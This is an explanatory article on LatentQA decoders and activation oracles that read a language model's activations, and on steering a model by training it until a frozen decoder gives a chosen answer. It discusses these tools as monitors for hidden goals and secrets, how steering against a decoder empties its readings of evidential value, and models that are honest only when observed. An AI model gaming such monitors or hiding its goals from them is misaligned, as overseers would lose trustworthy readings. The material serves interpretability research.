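# Steering a Language Model by Training Its Activations to Decode to Chosen Statements

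## What does it mean to steer a model through a decoder?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce each reply through a long series of calculations on lists of numbers. Training sets up these calculations without anyone designing them in detail, and people learn almost nothing by simply looking at the numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers represent. One of their newer tools is the decoder, a second language model that takes the first model's internal numbers as input and answers questions about them in ordinary English.

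Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026), in *LatentQA*, built a decoder of this kind and used it in two ways. They asked it questions to learn what another model, the target model, was about to do. They also chose an answer in advance and trained the target model until the decoder gave that answer. The second use is frozen-decoder steering, in which the decoder stays fixed while the target model changes.

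### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model predicts the next word from the words before it. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a model that assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the" after the words "So long and thanks for". To write text, the system picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and predicts again. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens mostly match words, but the German title of one of Einstein's papers has 12 words and 27 tokens.

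A model's predictions depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has billions of weights, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next.

Inside the model, each token becomes a vector, which is a list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each a block of computation with its own weights. In an earlier draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) put the usual height of the stack at 12 to 96 layers or more. A layer performs two operations on a token's vector. The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feedforward step then transforms the result. The layer adds both outputs to the vector it received:

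vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + feedforward output

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the vector at any depth equals the token's original vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, an activation typically has 4,096 numbers. They read about 50 tokens at a time, so each reading covers roughly 200,000 numbers. The model computes new activations for each message, while its weights stay the same.

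Because of attention, the activation for one token holds information about other tokens, and the whole method relies on this. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", "it" means the chicken, but changing "tired" to "wide" makes "it" mean the road. A model has to combine information from several words to handle such sentences. Attention also carries traces of an instruction at the start of a conversation into the activations of a later message, even if that message never refers to the instruction.

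### Reading activations

The standard tool for reading activations is the probe, a small classifier that predicts one property from them. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. A researcher trains the probe on labelled examples, such as activations from friendly and hostile sentences, and then applies it to new activations. It can predict only the property it was trained on, and it outputs a score or a label.

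Barez and colleagues warn that an accurate probe shows that an activation contains some information, but not that the model uses it. The residual stream can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. The same warning applies to decoders.

A language model can take the classifier's place if it can be fed another model's activations. Patching makes this possible, and *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) turned it into a general framework. The researcher runs a model on one text and saves an activation, then runs the same model or a different one on a second text and replaces the vector at a chosen token and layer with the saved one. The rest of the computation continues from the replacement. One second text used in the paper is "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", where the saved vector is inserted at the question mark. Each example repeats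 an item, so the model tends to continue with a word for whatever the vector represents. The second run has no access to the first text, so anything it gets right about that text must have come from the vector or a lucky guess.

Pan and colleagues found that methods that patch activations into an ordinary model are often brittle. Vectors from the middle of a network look unlike anything a model normally receives at its input. They therefore trained the receiving model, called the decoder, which starts as a copy of the target model and learns from thousands of questions and answers about activations. The decoder's input is a row of placeholder tokens followed by a question in English, and the target's activations replace the placeholders as the decoder runs. They call the task LatentQA, for question answering about "latents", another word for activations.

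In the paper's example of reading, a target model has hidden instructions to be Harry Potter. A user asks it for a sentence containing the word "antidote". The decoder receives the activations for the user's request and the question "What is the persona?", and answers "A wizard." The target model writes its sentence only after this, and the sentence has Professor Snape brewing an antidote.

A tool that can do this could serve as a monitor, which a developer uses to watch a model for unwanted behaviour or reasoning. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) gives an example closer to that purpose. The model in question had been further trained to play Taboo, a game in which it must lead the user to a secret word without saying it. A decoder that read the model's activations revealed both this objective and the word, "tree".

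### Losses, gradients and frozen models

Using a reading to change the target requires some concepts from ordinary training, starting with the loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is. For language models, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. In an example from Wellesley College lecture slides, a probability of 0.86 on the correct answer gives a loss of 0.15, while a probability of 0.14 gives 1.97. A probability of 1 would give a loss of zero.

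The gradient of the loss gives, for each adjustable number, how quickly the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. Training moves each number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then recalculates the gradient. The slides compare this to reaching the bottom of a canyon by looking for the steepest way down and taking it.

One model's weights can be trained on a loss computed from another model's output. The gradient of the loss can be calculated with respect to a decoder's inputs as easily as with respect to its weights. When those inputs are another model's activations, the calculation can continue backwards into the weights that produced them. The decoder is frozen if gradients pass through it in this way but its own weights stay fixed. Without freezing, training could lower the loss by teaching the decoder to give the chosen answer about any activation.

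The target's original weights also stay fixed. Training changes only a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small set of extra weights added to the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed it as a way to use fewer resources than retraining every weight. Each large table of weights gets two thin ones, whose product the model adds to the original. A 4,096 by 4,096 table holds about 16.8 million weights, while two thin tables of width 8 hold 65,536 between them. Hu and colleagues report that LoRA can cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000 on GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The LoRA changes how the target behaves, and removing it restores the original model.

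### The vegan dish

Pan and colleagues illustrate steering, which they also call control, with the example of a user who writes "Help me make a dish." The target model processes the request, and the decoder receives the resulting activations along with the question "What is the LLM's goal?" The developer wants the answer to be "Promote veganism." The question and this answer together are the target statement.

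At the start, nothing about the target model suggests veganism, so the decoder presumably gives that answer a low probability and the loss is high. The gradient flows back through the frozen decoder and the activations to the target's LoRA, which changes slightly to make "Promote veganism" more probable. Training repeats this step over many requests. By the end, the decoder gives the chosen answer, and the target suggests a mushroom burger when asked again for help with a dish.

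The burger example comes from a diagram of the method. In their reported experiments, Pan and colleagues use other statements, such as that the model is an unbiased person.

### Other ways to change a model

The simplest way to get vegan recipes from a model is to prompt it with an instruction such as "suggest only vegan food". Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, and its effect depends on the instruction being in the text the model reads.

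Fine-tuning trains a finished model further. In the most common form, the developer collects requests with suitable replies (in this example, vegan recipes) and trains the model to give those replies a higher probability. Other forms use pairs of better and worse replies, or a reward for good ones. In each case, the training signal comes from what the model writes.

A steering vector acts on the activations directly. Developers usually compute the vector v by averaging the activations from texts that show a behaviour and subtracting the average from texts that do not. While the model runs, they replace an activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. Barez and colleagues judge that such vectors reliably shift traits like a model's tendency to refuse requests, but that a vector found in one setting may fail in another. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, note that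 such methods often do worse than a prompt.

Many researchers use the word "steering" only for this last technique. *When Is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), for example, restricts it to vectors that a developer injects while the model runs, without changing the weights. By that definition, frozen-decoder steering is fine-tuning, because it changes the model's weights. Pan and colleagues use the word more broadly, with some justification, because their training signal, like a steering vector, applies to activations rather than replies.

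Steering through a decoder has an unusual objective. The developer writes a sentence about the model's internal state and leaves the output to follow from that state, whereas fine-tuning on recipes specifies the output and lets training find some internal change that produces it. Training through a decoder therefore needs no vegan recipes. Pan and colleagues draw the requests from a public collection of general instructions, and the loss depends only on the probability the decoder assigns to the target statement.

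Steering through a decoder is attractive partly because different internal states can produce the same output. Pan and colleagues describe a model that is instructed to play the mathematician Claude Shannon and hints that it is a codebreaker. The hint fits Alan Turing equally well, so a reader can't tell from the transcript which of the two the model is playing, but the activations can reveal it. For the same reason, a reply that suits either persona is a poor training example for someone who wants Shannon in particular, whereas a statement about the persona names Shannon explicitly. The same would apply to goals, where the stakes are higher because a model that is honest and one that is honest only when observed may write identical replies while they are being observed.

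All of this assumes that the decoder's answers track what they describe. The training raises the probability that one particular decoder assigns to one particular string of words, rather than acting on the target's goal. That probability could rise because the target comes to promote veganism, or because its activations take on a pattern that the decoder associates with those words while the recipes stay much the same. The second is possible because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a model need not use everything its activations contain. So the first question about the method is whether the target model changes in the way those words describe.

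Steering also affects what a developer can learn from the decoder. Before any steering, the reading "Promote veganism" would have been evidence about the target model. After training the target to produce that reading, a developer should expect to see it whether or not the model has taken up the goal. This matters little for recipes, but it matters more if the chosen answer is that the model's goal is to be honest with its users. A developer who has trained for that answer can no longer cite it, on its own, as evidence of honesty. The training may also have weakened the decoder as a monitor in other respects. Experiments are needed to determine how much, and researchers disagree about whether developers should train models on interpretability tools at all.

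## How is the decoder trained to answer questions about activations?

A decoder learns from examples, each made up of some activations, a question about them and the correct answer. The correct answers are hard to get because no expert can label activations by looking at them. In Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), Pan and colleagues instead give the target model an instruction and ask the decoder questions whose answers follow from it. For example, if the target has just read that it should be a pirate, "Like a pirate" is a reasonable answer to "How will the assistant speak?", and they can write that answer without knowing which numbers represent piracy.

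### Examples with known answers

Each example starts from a control, which is an instruction such as "Be a pirate", and a stimulus, which is an ordinary message such as "What color is the sky?" Given both, the target produces a reply, called the completion, such as "It be blue, matey!" Without the control, the target would reply in its usual style, leaving little to ask about.

Pan and colleagues wrote the first controls by hand, then used o1-preview, an OpenAI model, to propose more, expand each one into a short dialogue, and write questions and answers about the result. Some questions ask for a description of the control. For the pirate, one question is "What is the model's goal?" and the answer is "To sail the Seven Seas." Others ask what the control would imply in a new situation. One control tells the model to show a brief sense of triumphant hubris, and a question asks how the model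 would talk about past difficulties. The answer is that it would describe them as if overcoming them had been almost second nature.

The prompts to o1-preview prohibited any stimulus that revealed the control. For example, one control tells the model to ask a question that creates a paradox. The prompt says it would be a mistake for the user to mention a fascination with brain teasers, since that message alone reveals the goal. The corrected message only asks whether the model has any interesting thoughts to share. The questions for the decoder could not mention the goal either. If the user's message or the question revealed the answer, the decoder could learn to answer without using the traces that the control leaves in the activations.

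The finished dataset has 16,732 examples. Of these, 4,670 concern goals and 3,359 concern personas, and both kinds are about how the model will behave. The other 8,703, slightly more than half, are "extractive" items, which test whether the decoder can recover information from a text. In these items, the control supplies information, such as a fact about the 1996 Olympics, and the questions ask about it.

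### Preventing shortcuts

In early experiments, decoders trained on a simple version of this dataset often failed on new inputs. Pan and colleagues name three design decisions that helped.

Some training examples mask the control, which means the decoder receives only the activations of the text that follows it. The activation for "pirate" still contains much of the original vector for that word, so a decoder that received it could copy the answer. Masking forces the decoder to rely on the information about the control that attention has carried into the later text's activations.

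During training, the decoder sometimes receives the activations of the control itself, sometimes those of the stimulus alone, and sometimes those of the stimulus and the completion. With the stimulus alone, it has to predict how the target will behave before the target has written anything. This case is the closest to steering, where the decoder reads the activations for a user's request.

Their third decision was how to get completions that match the instruction. If the target model doesn't follow "Imagine you are a pirate", an answer about pirates describes the instruction but not the model's behaviour. Pan and colleagues therefore used a more emphatic instruction that tells the model to fill its responses with the properties in question. They also had a more capable model write some of the completions, which they consider the more robust solution. The drawback is that the target's activations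 then come from processing another model's reply rather than generating its own.

### The training step

The decoder, a copy of the target with a LoRA added, receives the activations in place of its placeholder tokens, followed by the question. The activations come from one layer of the target and enter at one chosen layer of the decoder. If the correct answer consists of the tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, training lowers the loss

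L = −Σ log p(aₜ | activations, question, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the answer. The decoder sees the correct answer up to each token and predicts the next one. The loss therefore measures how probable the decoder finds that particular answer, whether or not it would have chosen the same words. During this stage only the decoder's LoRA changes, and the target stays as it was.

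The main experiments use Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. To decide where to read activations and where to insert them, Pan and colleagues trained a decoder for each of 25 pairs of layers and measured its loss on examples held back from training. Reading at layer 15, about halfway up the target, and inserting at layer 0 of the decoder gave the lowest loss, 1.013. Inserting at layer 7 instead gave 1.017, and reading and inserting at layer 7 gave 1.024.

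If these losses are averages per token, as is usual, the best decoder gave the tokens of the correct answer a geometric mean probability of about 0.36, and the runner-up's figure is almost identical. With one result per pair of layers and no error bars, we can't tell which of the leading pairs is best, but late insertion is clearly worse. For activations from layer 15, the loss rises from 1.013 to 1.269 as the insertion point moves from layer 0 to layer 30. Pan and colleagues explain that middle layers hold the most information about meaning, while early insertion leaves the decoder more layers in which to process it. Training teaches the decoder to handle the mismatch between the two layers.

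### Two tests of reading

For the first test, Pan and colleagues gave the target model a hidden instruction to pretend to be a famous person or character. The easy list had 25 fictional characters, scientists and political figures, and the hard list had 25 scientists. None of these personas appeared in the decoder's training. The decoder received activations from the user's messages, which were general instructions unrelated to the persona. It answered questions such as "What is the assistant's most famous discovery?", and GPT-4 used the answers to pick a persona from the list. If GPT-4 picked the wrong one, the researchers added another dialogue and tried again, up to a total of five dialogues. These retries make the absolute scores somewhat generous, but every method was allowed the same number.

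For comparison, GPT-4 read the whole dialogue, including the target's replies, and picked a persona. The decoder beat GPT-4 by 2.7 percentage points on the easy list and 18.7 on the hard one. It beat SelfIE, which patches activations into an untrained copy of the model, by more than 75 points on both lists. The large gain over SelfIE is good evidence that the training works, and the gain over GPT-4 suggests that the activations contain information about the persona that the replies don't reveal, particularly when the candidates are all scientists.

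Accuracy rose sharply with model size. The Llama-3 model with 1 billion parameters scored 30% on the easy list and 12% on the hard list, the 3-billion model scored 96% and 88%, and the 8-billion model scored 100% and 92%. The target and the decoder grew together, so the results don't show whether larger models have activations that are easier to decode or make better decoders. The method also worked on Google's Gemma-3-4b, with 90% accuracy on the easy list and 80% on the hard one.

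In the second test, the target reads a phrase that mentions a subject, such as "the World Cup winner Italy", and the decoder must use the resulting activations to answer a factual question about that subject, such as "What is the currency of the country?" The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Fact | Linear probe | Untrained patching | LIT decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 17.7 | 24.3 | 86.9 |
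| Country a food comes from | 5.1 | 36.2 | 68.9 |
| Position an athlete plays | 75.9 | 51.0 | 65.2 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 53.8 | 28.9 | 90.4 |
| Company behind a product | 58.9 | 28.0 | 71.5 |
| Constellation of a star | 17.5 | 24.6 | 39.2 |

On average, the decoder scores 32.2 points higher than the probes and 38.2 points higher than untrained patching. The comparison with the probes is weak, however, because Pan and colleagues copied the probe figures from *Patchscopes*, whose experiments used GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters. Those probes also had little training data, since half of the twelve tasks in that paper had fewer than 40 examples. The table therefore can't show how a probe and a decoder would compare on the same model.

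Pan and colleagues did run untrained patching on Llama-3, which makes that comparison fairer, but the size of the gap depends on the set-up. Untrained patching averaged about 52% on the same six tasks in the original GPT-J experiments, against 32% in Pan and colleagues' experiments. The original scoring was more lenient, counting an answer as correct if patching worked at any insertion layer.

A correct answer also doesn't prove that the activation contained the fact. *Patchscopes* points out that the computation after patching can add information. A decoder that recognises Italy can supply "euro" from its own knowledge. Similarly, a decoder might recognise a topic in the activations and fill in a plausible goal.

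*Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA from the released code and trained weights. Other groups have trained working decoders on the same data, so the problem is probably in the release rather than the idea.

### Activation oracles

A decoder that has learned only from instructions and dialogues may be of little use for other questions. Karvonen and colleagues set out to train decoders that could answer questions of any kind about activations, and they named these activation oracles. Their training set has about a million examples:

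- 64,000 come from Pan and colleagues' dataset.
- 336,000 are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive or a statement is true.
- 600,000 ask the oracle to predict the words that came before or after the text behind the activations.

The last task needs no labels because the original text supplies the answer, so researchers can produce as many examples as they like. They also trained the oracles on activations from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the target model, with inputs ranging from a single vector to a long sequence of them.

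The activations enter the oracle differently too. Replacing the placeholder's vector caused trouble in training, as vectors at the placeholder positions grew up to 100,000 times longer. Karvonen and colleagues instead add the activation to the vector already there, after rescaling it to the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the placeholder's vector after the oracle's second layer, v is the target's activation, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Activations from different layers therefore enter the oracle at a comparable scale.

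The hardest tests used targets that had learned something in further training and would not reveal it. The oracles had not been trained on activations from such models. In the Taboo game, an oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internal activity. When the secret was a coded instruction, the oracle succeeded 59% of the time and the best such method 52%. Methods that only prompted the target did at least as well as the oracles on one of the three secret-keeping tasks.

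In another experiment, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the biographies of 100 fictional people and then gave them only a name. When asked about the person's favourite food or sport, the oracles for the open models answered correctly about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained decoder. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These scores are low, but the models had not learned the biographies robustly. They answered more than 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but did little better than chance when the same questions required a yes or no.

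Broader training accounts for some of the improvement. The full mixture did best in ten of twelve combinations of model and test. When the total was held at 400,000 examples, the mixture that included word prediction still scored higher on most measures, so the gain doesn't come only from having more data. Training on Pan and colleagues' data alone produced a competitive but less stable oracle. On a test of whether a model secretly believed its user to be male or female, that oracle scored 91% at its best learning rate (the size of the training steps) and 65% at the second best.

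*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the released oracles' answers were often too vague to check, or confidently wrong when the question required detail. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, attribute some of this to Pan and colleagues' dataset. They think many of its answers are hard to recover from the activations, which may teach a decoder to guess. They also object that its questions are more about details of a prompt than about the target's own reasoning.

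Bauer and colleagues' replacement dataset uses reasoning written by the target model. Another model splits this text in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the first part's words but plausibly answerable from its activations. Switching to this dataset raised the score on their benchmark, where zero means chance, from 0.244 to 0.310. Reading five neighbouring layers, using more of the target's own text and strengthening the inserted activations raised it further, to 0.435. Bauer and colleagues still call the gain in capability marginal, and think the larger benefit is that the oracle is easier to use.

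### One decoder for several models

LIT decoders and activation oracles normally read activations from the model they were copied from, or from a further-trained version of it. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) removes this restriction with an adapter, a small network that translates one model's activations into vectors another model can take as input. This is necessary because two models may use vectors of different lengths, and even if the lengths match, the same numbers would mean different things.

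Training has two stages. First, the adapter learns to translate a single activation so that an unmodified decoder can reconstruct the text that produced it. The adapter and a LoRA on the decoder are then trained together on about 950,000 pairs to answer questions. To read another model's activations, researchers can keep the decoder and its LoRA fixed and train only a new adapter. All the texts are at most 64 tokens long, and each layer of each model needs its own adapter.

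The system used one Qwen3 decoder with 4 billion parameters to read activations from Llama, Gemma and Yi models with up to 34 billion parameters. The researchers scored answers with BERTScore, which measures how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the Qwen decoder scored 0.369, compared with 0.370 for a LatentQA decoder copied from Llama, 0.362 for an activation oracle and −0.147 for untrained patching. On activations from Qwen3-4B, LatentQA scored 0.327 and the activation oracle scored 0.234, so the oracles' broader training is not an advantage on every test.

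A fluent answer does not prove that the decoder read the activations. In one control experiment, the researchers removed the adapter's output and left the decoder with only its trained LoRA and the question. The decoder kept much of its ability on classification questions, though it did much worse on facts and summaries. Some of its accuracy evidently came from knowing what answers to such questions usually look like.

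### What a decoder needs in order to supply a loss

Steering requires a gradient as well as good answers from the decoder. GPT-4 can't provide a gradient by reading a transcript, because text consists of discrete tokens, which can't be varied continuously. A decoder takes the activations themselves as input, and gradients can pass through whether the activations replace a vector or are rescaled and added to one. Patching without training the decoder is also differentiable, but training makes the decoder's words correspond more closely to the activations. Without that, the gradient would have little to do with the target statement.

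LIT inserts the activation unchanged, so both its direction and its length can affect the loss. An activation oracle first divides the activation v by its length ‖v‖, so making v longer or shorter doesn't change the loss. Steering through an oracle could therefore lower the loss only by changing the activation's direction.

Breadth matters because the developer wants to write a new target statement without collecting the new data that a new probe would require. A decoder can score "Promote veganism" immediately, but how meaningful the score is depends on how well the decoder generalises to that goal. If it predicts the answer mainly from the wording of the question, as in the experiment without adapter output, the activations have little effect on the loss and the gradient provides little useful guidance.

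The decoder must also work on unfamiliar activations, since steering changes the target but not the decoder. The results on secret-keeping models are encouraging because those oracles could interpret activations from targets that had changed after the oracles were trained. But those targets had not been trained to alter the oracles' answers, as a steered target is. Depth is another limit. Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracles classified well at depths of 33% and 66%, where they had not been trained, but much worse at 0% and 10%.

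A decoder copied from the target is convenient because the vectors have the right length and the two models start with the same internal representations. Using a copy also seems to improve accuracy somewhat. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, models generally decoded their own activations slightly better than the shared decoder did, although the researchers consider the two largely comparable. Larger decoders also tended to do better, so a bigger model from another family might make up for not sharing the target's representations.

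*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) provides stronger but less direct evidence for using the same model as the decoder. Its researchers trained a model to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate "observer" role. They measured how well the answers separated bad behaviour from good, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The observer scored 0.907 and an activation oracle for the same model scored 0.796. Two larger outside models, which saw the conversation but no activations, scored 0.684 and 0.647 after the same training. The result is therefore evidence for the value of access to a model's internals more than for the value of a copied decoder. The observer would also be awkward to use for steering because it shares its weights with the model it describes. Training that model would change the observer too, whereas a separate copy can stay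 frozen.

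## How is the target model changed until the decoder gives the chosen answer?

To steer the target model, Pan and colleagues freeze the decoder and train a new LoRA on the target, reversing the two models' roles in the decoder's training. Both stages use the same kind of loss, the negative log probability of an answer, so they differ mainly in which weights are trained.

### The loss and the path of its gradient

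Call the user's request x, and let h stand for the activations that the target computes for x at layer k. The target statement consists of a question q and an answer a. The loss is

L = −log p_D(a | h, q)

where p_D is the probability that the decoder D assigns to the answer. The decoder's weights are constants in this formula. Training can vary only h, and only through the target's LoRA weights, θ. The chain rule of calculus therefore splits the gradient into two factors:

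∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂h · ∂h/∂θ

The first factor has one entry for each number in the activations, roughly 200,000 for a typical request. The software computes it by working backwards from the answer, through the decoder's layers, to the placeholder positions where h entered. Reversing the factor's sign gives the direction that makes the answer more probable, which Pan and colleagues call STEER.

The second factor describes how the activations change with the LoRA weights. To include it, the software continues backpropagating through the target, from layer k to layer 0. The simplest training step then replaces θ with θ − η · ∂L/∂θ, where the learning rate η sets the step size.

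The answer is usually a sentence, so L is a sum with one term per token, and most of the gradient tends to come from the few tokens whose probabilities depend on the activations. Take the answer "The assistant will talk like a pirate." The decoder can predict "assistant" after "The" whatever the activations contain, so changing h has little effect on that term. It is unlikely to predict "pirate" unless h contains some sign of one. If it gives "assistant" a probability of 0.9 and "pirate" a probability of 0.01, the two words add 0.11 and 4.6 to the loss.

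### One step with numbers

Suppose that an activation has only two numbers, h = (h₁, h₂), and that the decoder chooses between the desired answer and a single alternative. Its log-odds for the desired answer, meaning the logarithm of p/(1 − p), are h₁ + 2h₂. The probability of that answer is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(h₁ + 2h₂))

At the start h = (0, 0), so the log-odds are 0 and p is 0.50. For this decoder, the gradient of the loss works out as

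∂L/∂h = −(1 − p) · (1, 2) = (−0.5, −1.0)

With a learning rate of 1, the step subtracts this from h and gives h = (0.5, 1.0). The log-odds are now 0.5 + 2 × 1.0 = 2.5, and the probability of the chosen answer is 0.92. The table continues the example for two more steps.

| Steps taken | h | Log-odds | Probability of the chosen answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | (0.50, 1.00) | 2.50 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
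| 2 | (0.58, 1.15) | 2.88 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 3 | (0.63, 1.26) | 3.15 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

The second number moves twice as far as the first because it has twice the influence on the decoder's answer. The calculation does not depend on what the target itself uses the two numbers for.

Because of the factor (1 − p), the steps shrink quickly as the chosen answer becomes more probable. If the decoder already gives an answer a probability of 0.95 before any steering, the first step is a tenth as large as it would be from 0.50. Pan and colleagues mention "Is [Activation] biased?" with the answer "No" as a possible target statement. If a decoder would give that answer for almost any ordinary model, training on the statement would change very little.

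The example so far changed h directly, but the method changes the target's weights. Suppose the target computes h = x · w + b, where the request x is a single number, and w and b are pairs of weights that start at (0, 0). If training changes only w and uses only the request x = 1, the first step gives w = (0.5, 1.0) and the same probability of 0.92. The new weights also affect requests that were not used in training. The probability rises from 0.50 to 0.78 for x = 0.5 and falls to 0.08 for x = −1.

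Training on many different requests guards against this. If x = 1 and x = −1 both appear in training, their gradients for w cancel, while their gradients for b have the same sign and add up. Training then changes b, which shifts the activations by the same amount for every request. The real method also uses the same target statement for every request, and the loss doesn't require a more selective change, so the LoRA may learn a shift that depends little on what the user asked.

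### Turning an instruction into target statements

A developer could write the target statement by hand, as in the vegan example, but Pan and colleagues use the decoder to generate theirs. They describe the behaviour they want in an instruction, such as "Please speak like a pirate." The unsteered target model processes this instruction, and the decoder reads the resulting activations and answers 15 fixed questions, such as "How will the assistant express themselves?", "What is the overall demeanor of the assistant?" and "What is the assistant like?" Each question, paired with the decoder's answer, becomes a target statement.

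Using answers generated by the decoder is meant to keep them "in-distribution", meaning similar to those the decoder learned from. The decoder generates each answer by selecting the most probable token at each point, given activations that contain the instruction. A handwritten answer might contain a phrase that the decoder would rarely produce about any model. The loss would then stay high even for a target with the right persona, and part of the gradient would push the activations towards whatever makes the decoder produce that phrasing.

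The drawback is that the decoder influences what the developer trains for. To reduce stereotyping, Pan and colleagues told the target to imagine having no stereotypes and to answer with as little bias as possible. The instruction doesn't mention inclusivity, but 12 of the 15 answers contain "inclusive" or "inclusivity". Training on these answers therefore pushes towards activations that the decoder associates with inclusive language as well as with an absence of stereotypes. This addition is harmless and perhaps welcome, but with another instruction, the decoder might add something the developer doesn't want or misinterpret the instruction altogether. But the answers are in English, so a developer can check them before training.

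The fixed questions also narrow what the method trains for, because they cover personas, traits, tone and tendencies. None of them contains the word "goal", so the list doesn't include the question in the vegan diagram, "What is the LLM's goal?" A developer who uses this procedure to steer a goal is steering the description of an assistant that has the goal, unless they write further questions.

### The training recipe

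With the target statements ready, training needs requests for the target to process. Pan and colleagues take them from Dolly, a public dataset of instructions released by the software company Databricks. The procedure for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where k is 15, is as follows:

1. Write an instruction that describes the desired behaviour, and have the decoder turn it into 15 questions and answers.
2. Attach a LoRA to layers 0 to 15 of the target.
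3. Run the target on a request from Dolly, without the instruction, and take the activations for the request.
4. Give the decoder these activations and one of the questions, and compute the loss for the corresponding answer.
5. Carry the gradient back through the decoder and the activations, and update the target's LoRA.
6. Repeat with other requests and questions. When training ends, use the target with its LoRA and without the decoder.

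The decoder reads the instruction in step 1 and a request without an instruction in step 3. The loss is low only if the decoder describes the request in the same words it used for the instruction. This resembles the masked examples in the decoder's training, except that steering has no hidden instruction for attention to draw on, so the LoRA has to produce the traces that an instruction would have left.

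The target's LoRA covers both the attention and the feedforward weights. Its rank, the width of its thin tables, is 8, and its alpha is 16. Under the usual convention, the model multiplies the product of the two tables by alpha divided by rank, which is 2, before adding it to the original weights. The learning rate is 10⁻⁴. If the LoRA covers all seven weight tables in each of the 16 layers, it has about 10.5 million trainable weights, or 0.13% of the model. The decoder's LoRA is larger, with rank 32 and alpha 64. Training the decoder can run on four Nvidia A100 data-centre chips, and steering runs on one.

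Pan's doctoral dissertation, *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (2026), repeats this recipe with the same settings. Neither version gives the number of training steps or a rule for when to stop. A natural reference point would be the decoder's loss on the 15 answers when it reads the instructed model. Training to a lower loss would make the answers more probable than the instruction makes them.

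Repeating the procedure also requires the decoder. The user aypan17 provides one on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, in *latentqa_llama-3-8b-instruct*, but the 13.6-megabyte file is too small to match the published settings. A rank-32 LoRA on even one feedforward weight matrix in each of Llama's 32 layers would take about 38 megabytes at two bytes per weight. The file may come from an earlier version of the work, so someone who steers with it may not be using the decoder behind the published results. The mismatch could also be one reason for the failed reproduction that *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* reports.

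### Reading one layer or every layer

The LoRA stops at layer k because the decoder reads the activations that leave layer k, and later layers can't affect those activations while the target processes the request. The gradient for any weight above layer k is therefore zero, so training would never change a LoRA there.

Pan and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the activations in step 3. In the first, the decoder reads only layer k, and each pair of a request and a target statement gives one update. In the second, it reads layers 0 to k in turn, and each pair gives one update per layer. With one request, 15 statements and k = 15, the first gives 15 updates and the second gives 240, because there are 16 layers. The second worked better, and they used it for their experiments.

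This is somewhat surprising, since the decoder was trained to read only layer 15, the last of the layers it reads in steering. The scores for factual questions in the previous section, which are averages over the first 15 layers, are some evidence that it can read other layers too. But those questions are probably easier to answer from an early layer than questions about a persona. A phrase that mentions Italy puts information about Italy into the activations from the start, whereas information about a persona has to reach a request's activations through attention. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles did much worse in the earliest layers than in the middle, which also suggests that some of the readings used for steering are unreliable.

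Reading every layer also changes where the training takes effect. When the decoder reads layer 5, the gradient reaches only the LoRA weights in layers 0 to 5. So the weights in layer 0 receive a gradient from all 16 readings, while those in layer 15 receive one from a single reading. A shift that the LoRA introduces at layer 0 also stays in the residual stream unless later layers cancel it.

Pan and colleagues don't give figures for the comparison or explain the difference. The direct signal to the early layers may help, or the target may change more robustly when the statement has to be readable at every depth. The second approach might also do better simply because it makes 16 times as many updates from the same data. A comparison with equal numbers of updates would help separate these explanations.

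### Why training changes weights rather than activations

The decoder's gradient applies first to activations, and Pan and colleagues note that a developer could use it without changing the target's weights. For a given request, the developer would run the target as far as layer k and repeatedly adjust h until the decoder gave the chosen answer with high probability. The target would then continue from the adjusted h.

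The paper's stated reason for changing the weights is to save computation. Adjusting h directly requires running the decoder forwards and backwards many times for every new message before the target can write anything. With a LoRA, the developer runs the optimisation only once. The steered target then runs without the decoder, and if the developer merges the LoRA into the original weights, the target runs as fast as it did before.

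Changing weights also restricts the solution. Optimising h for a single request can change each of its 200,000 numbers independently, and may well give a combination that no text would produce in the target. With a LoRA, the activations have to come from processing the request, and the same 10.5 million weights have to work for every request in the training set, which rules out solutions that work for only one.

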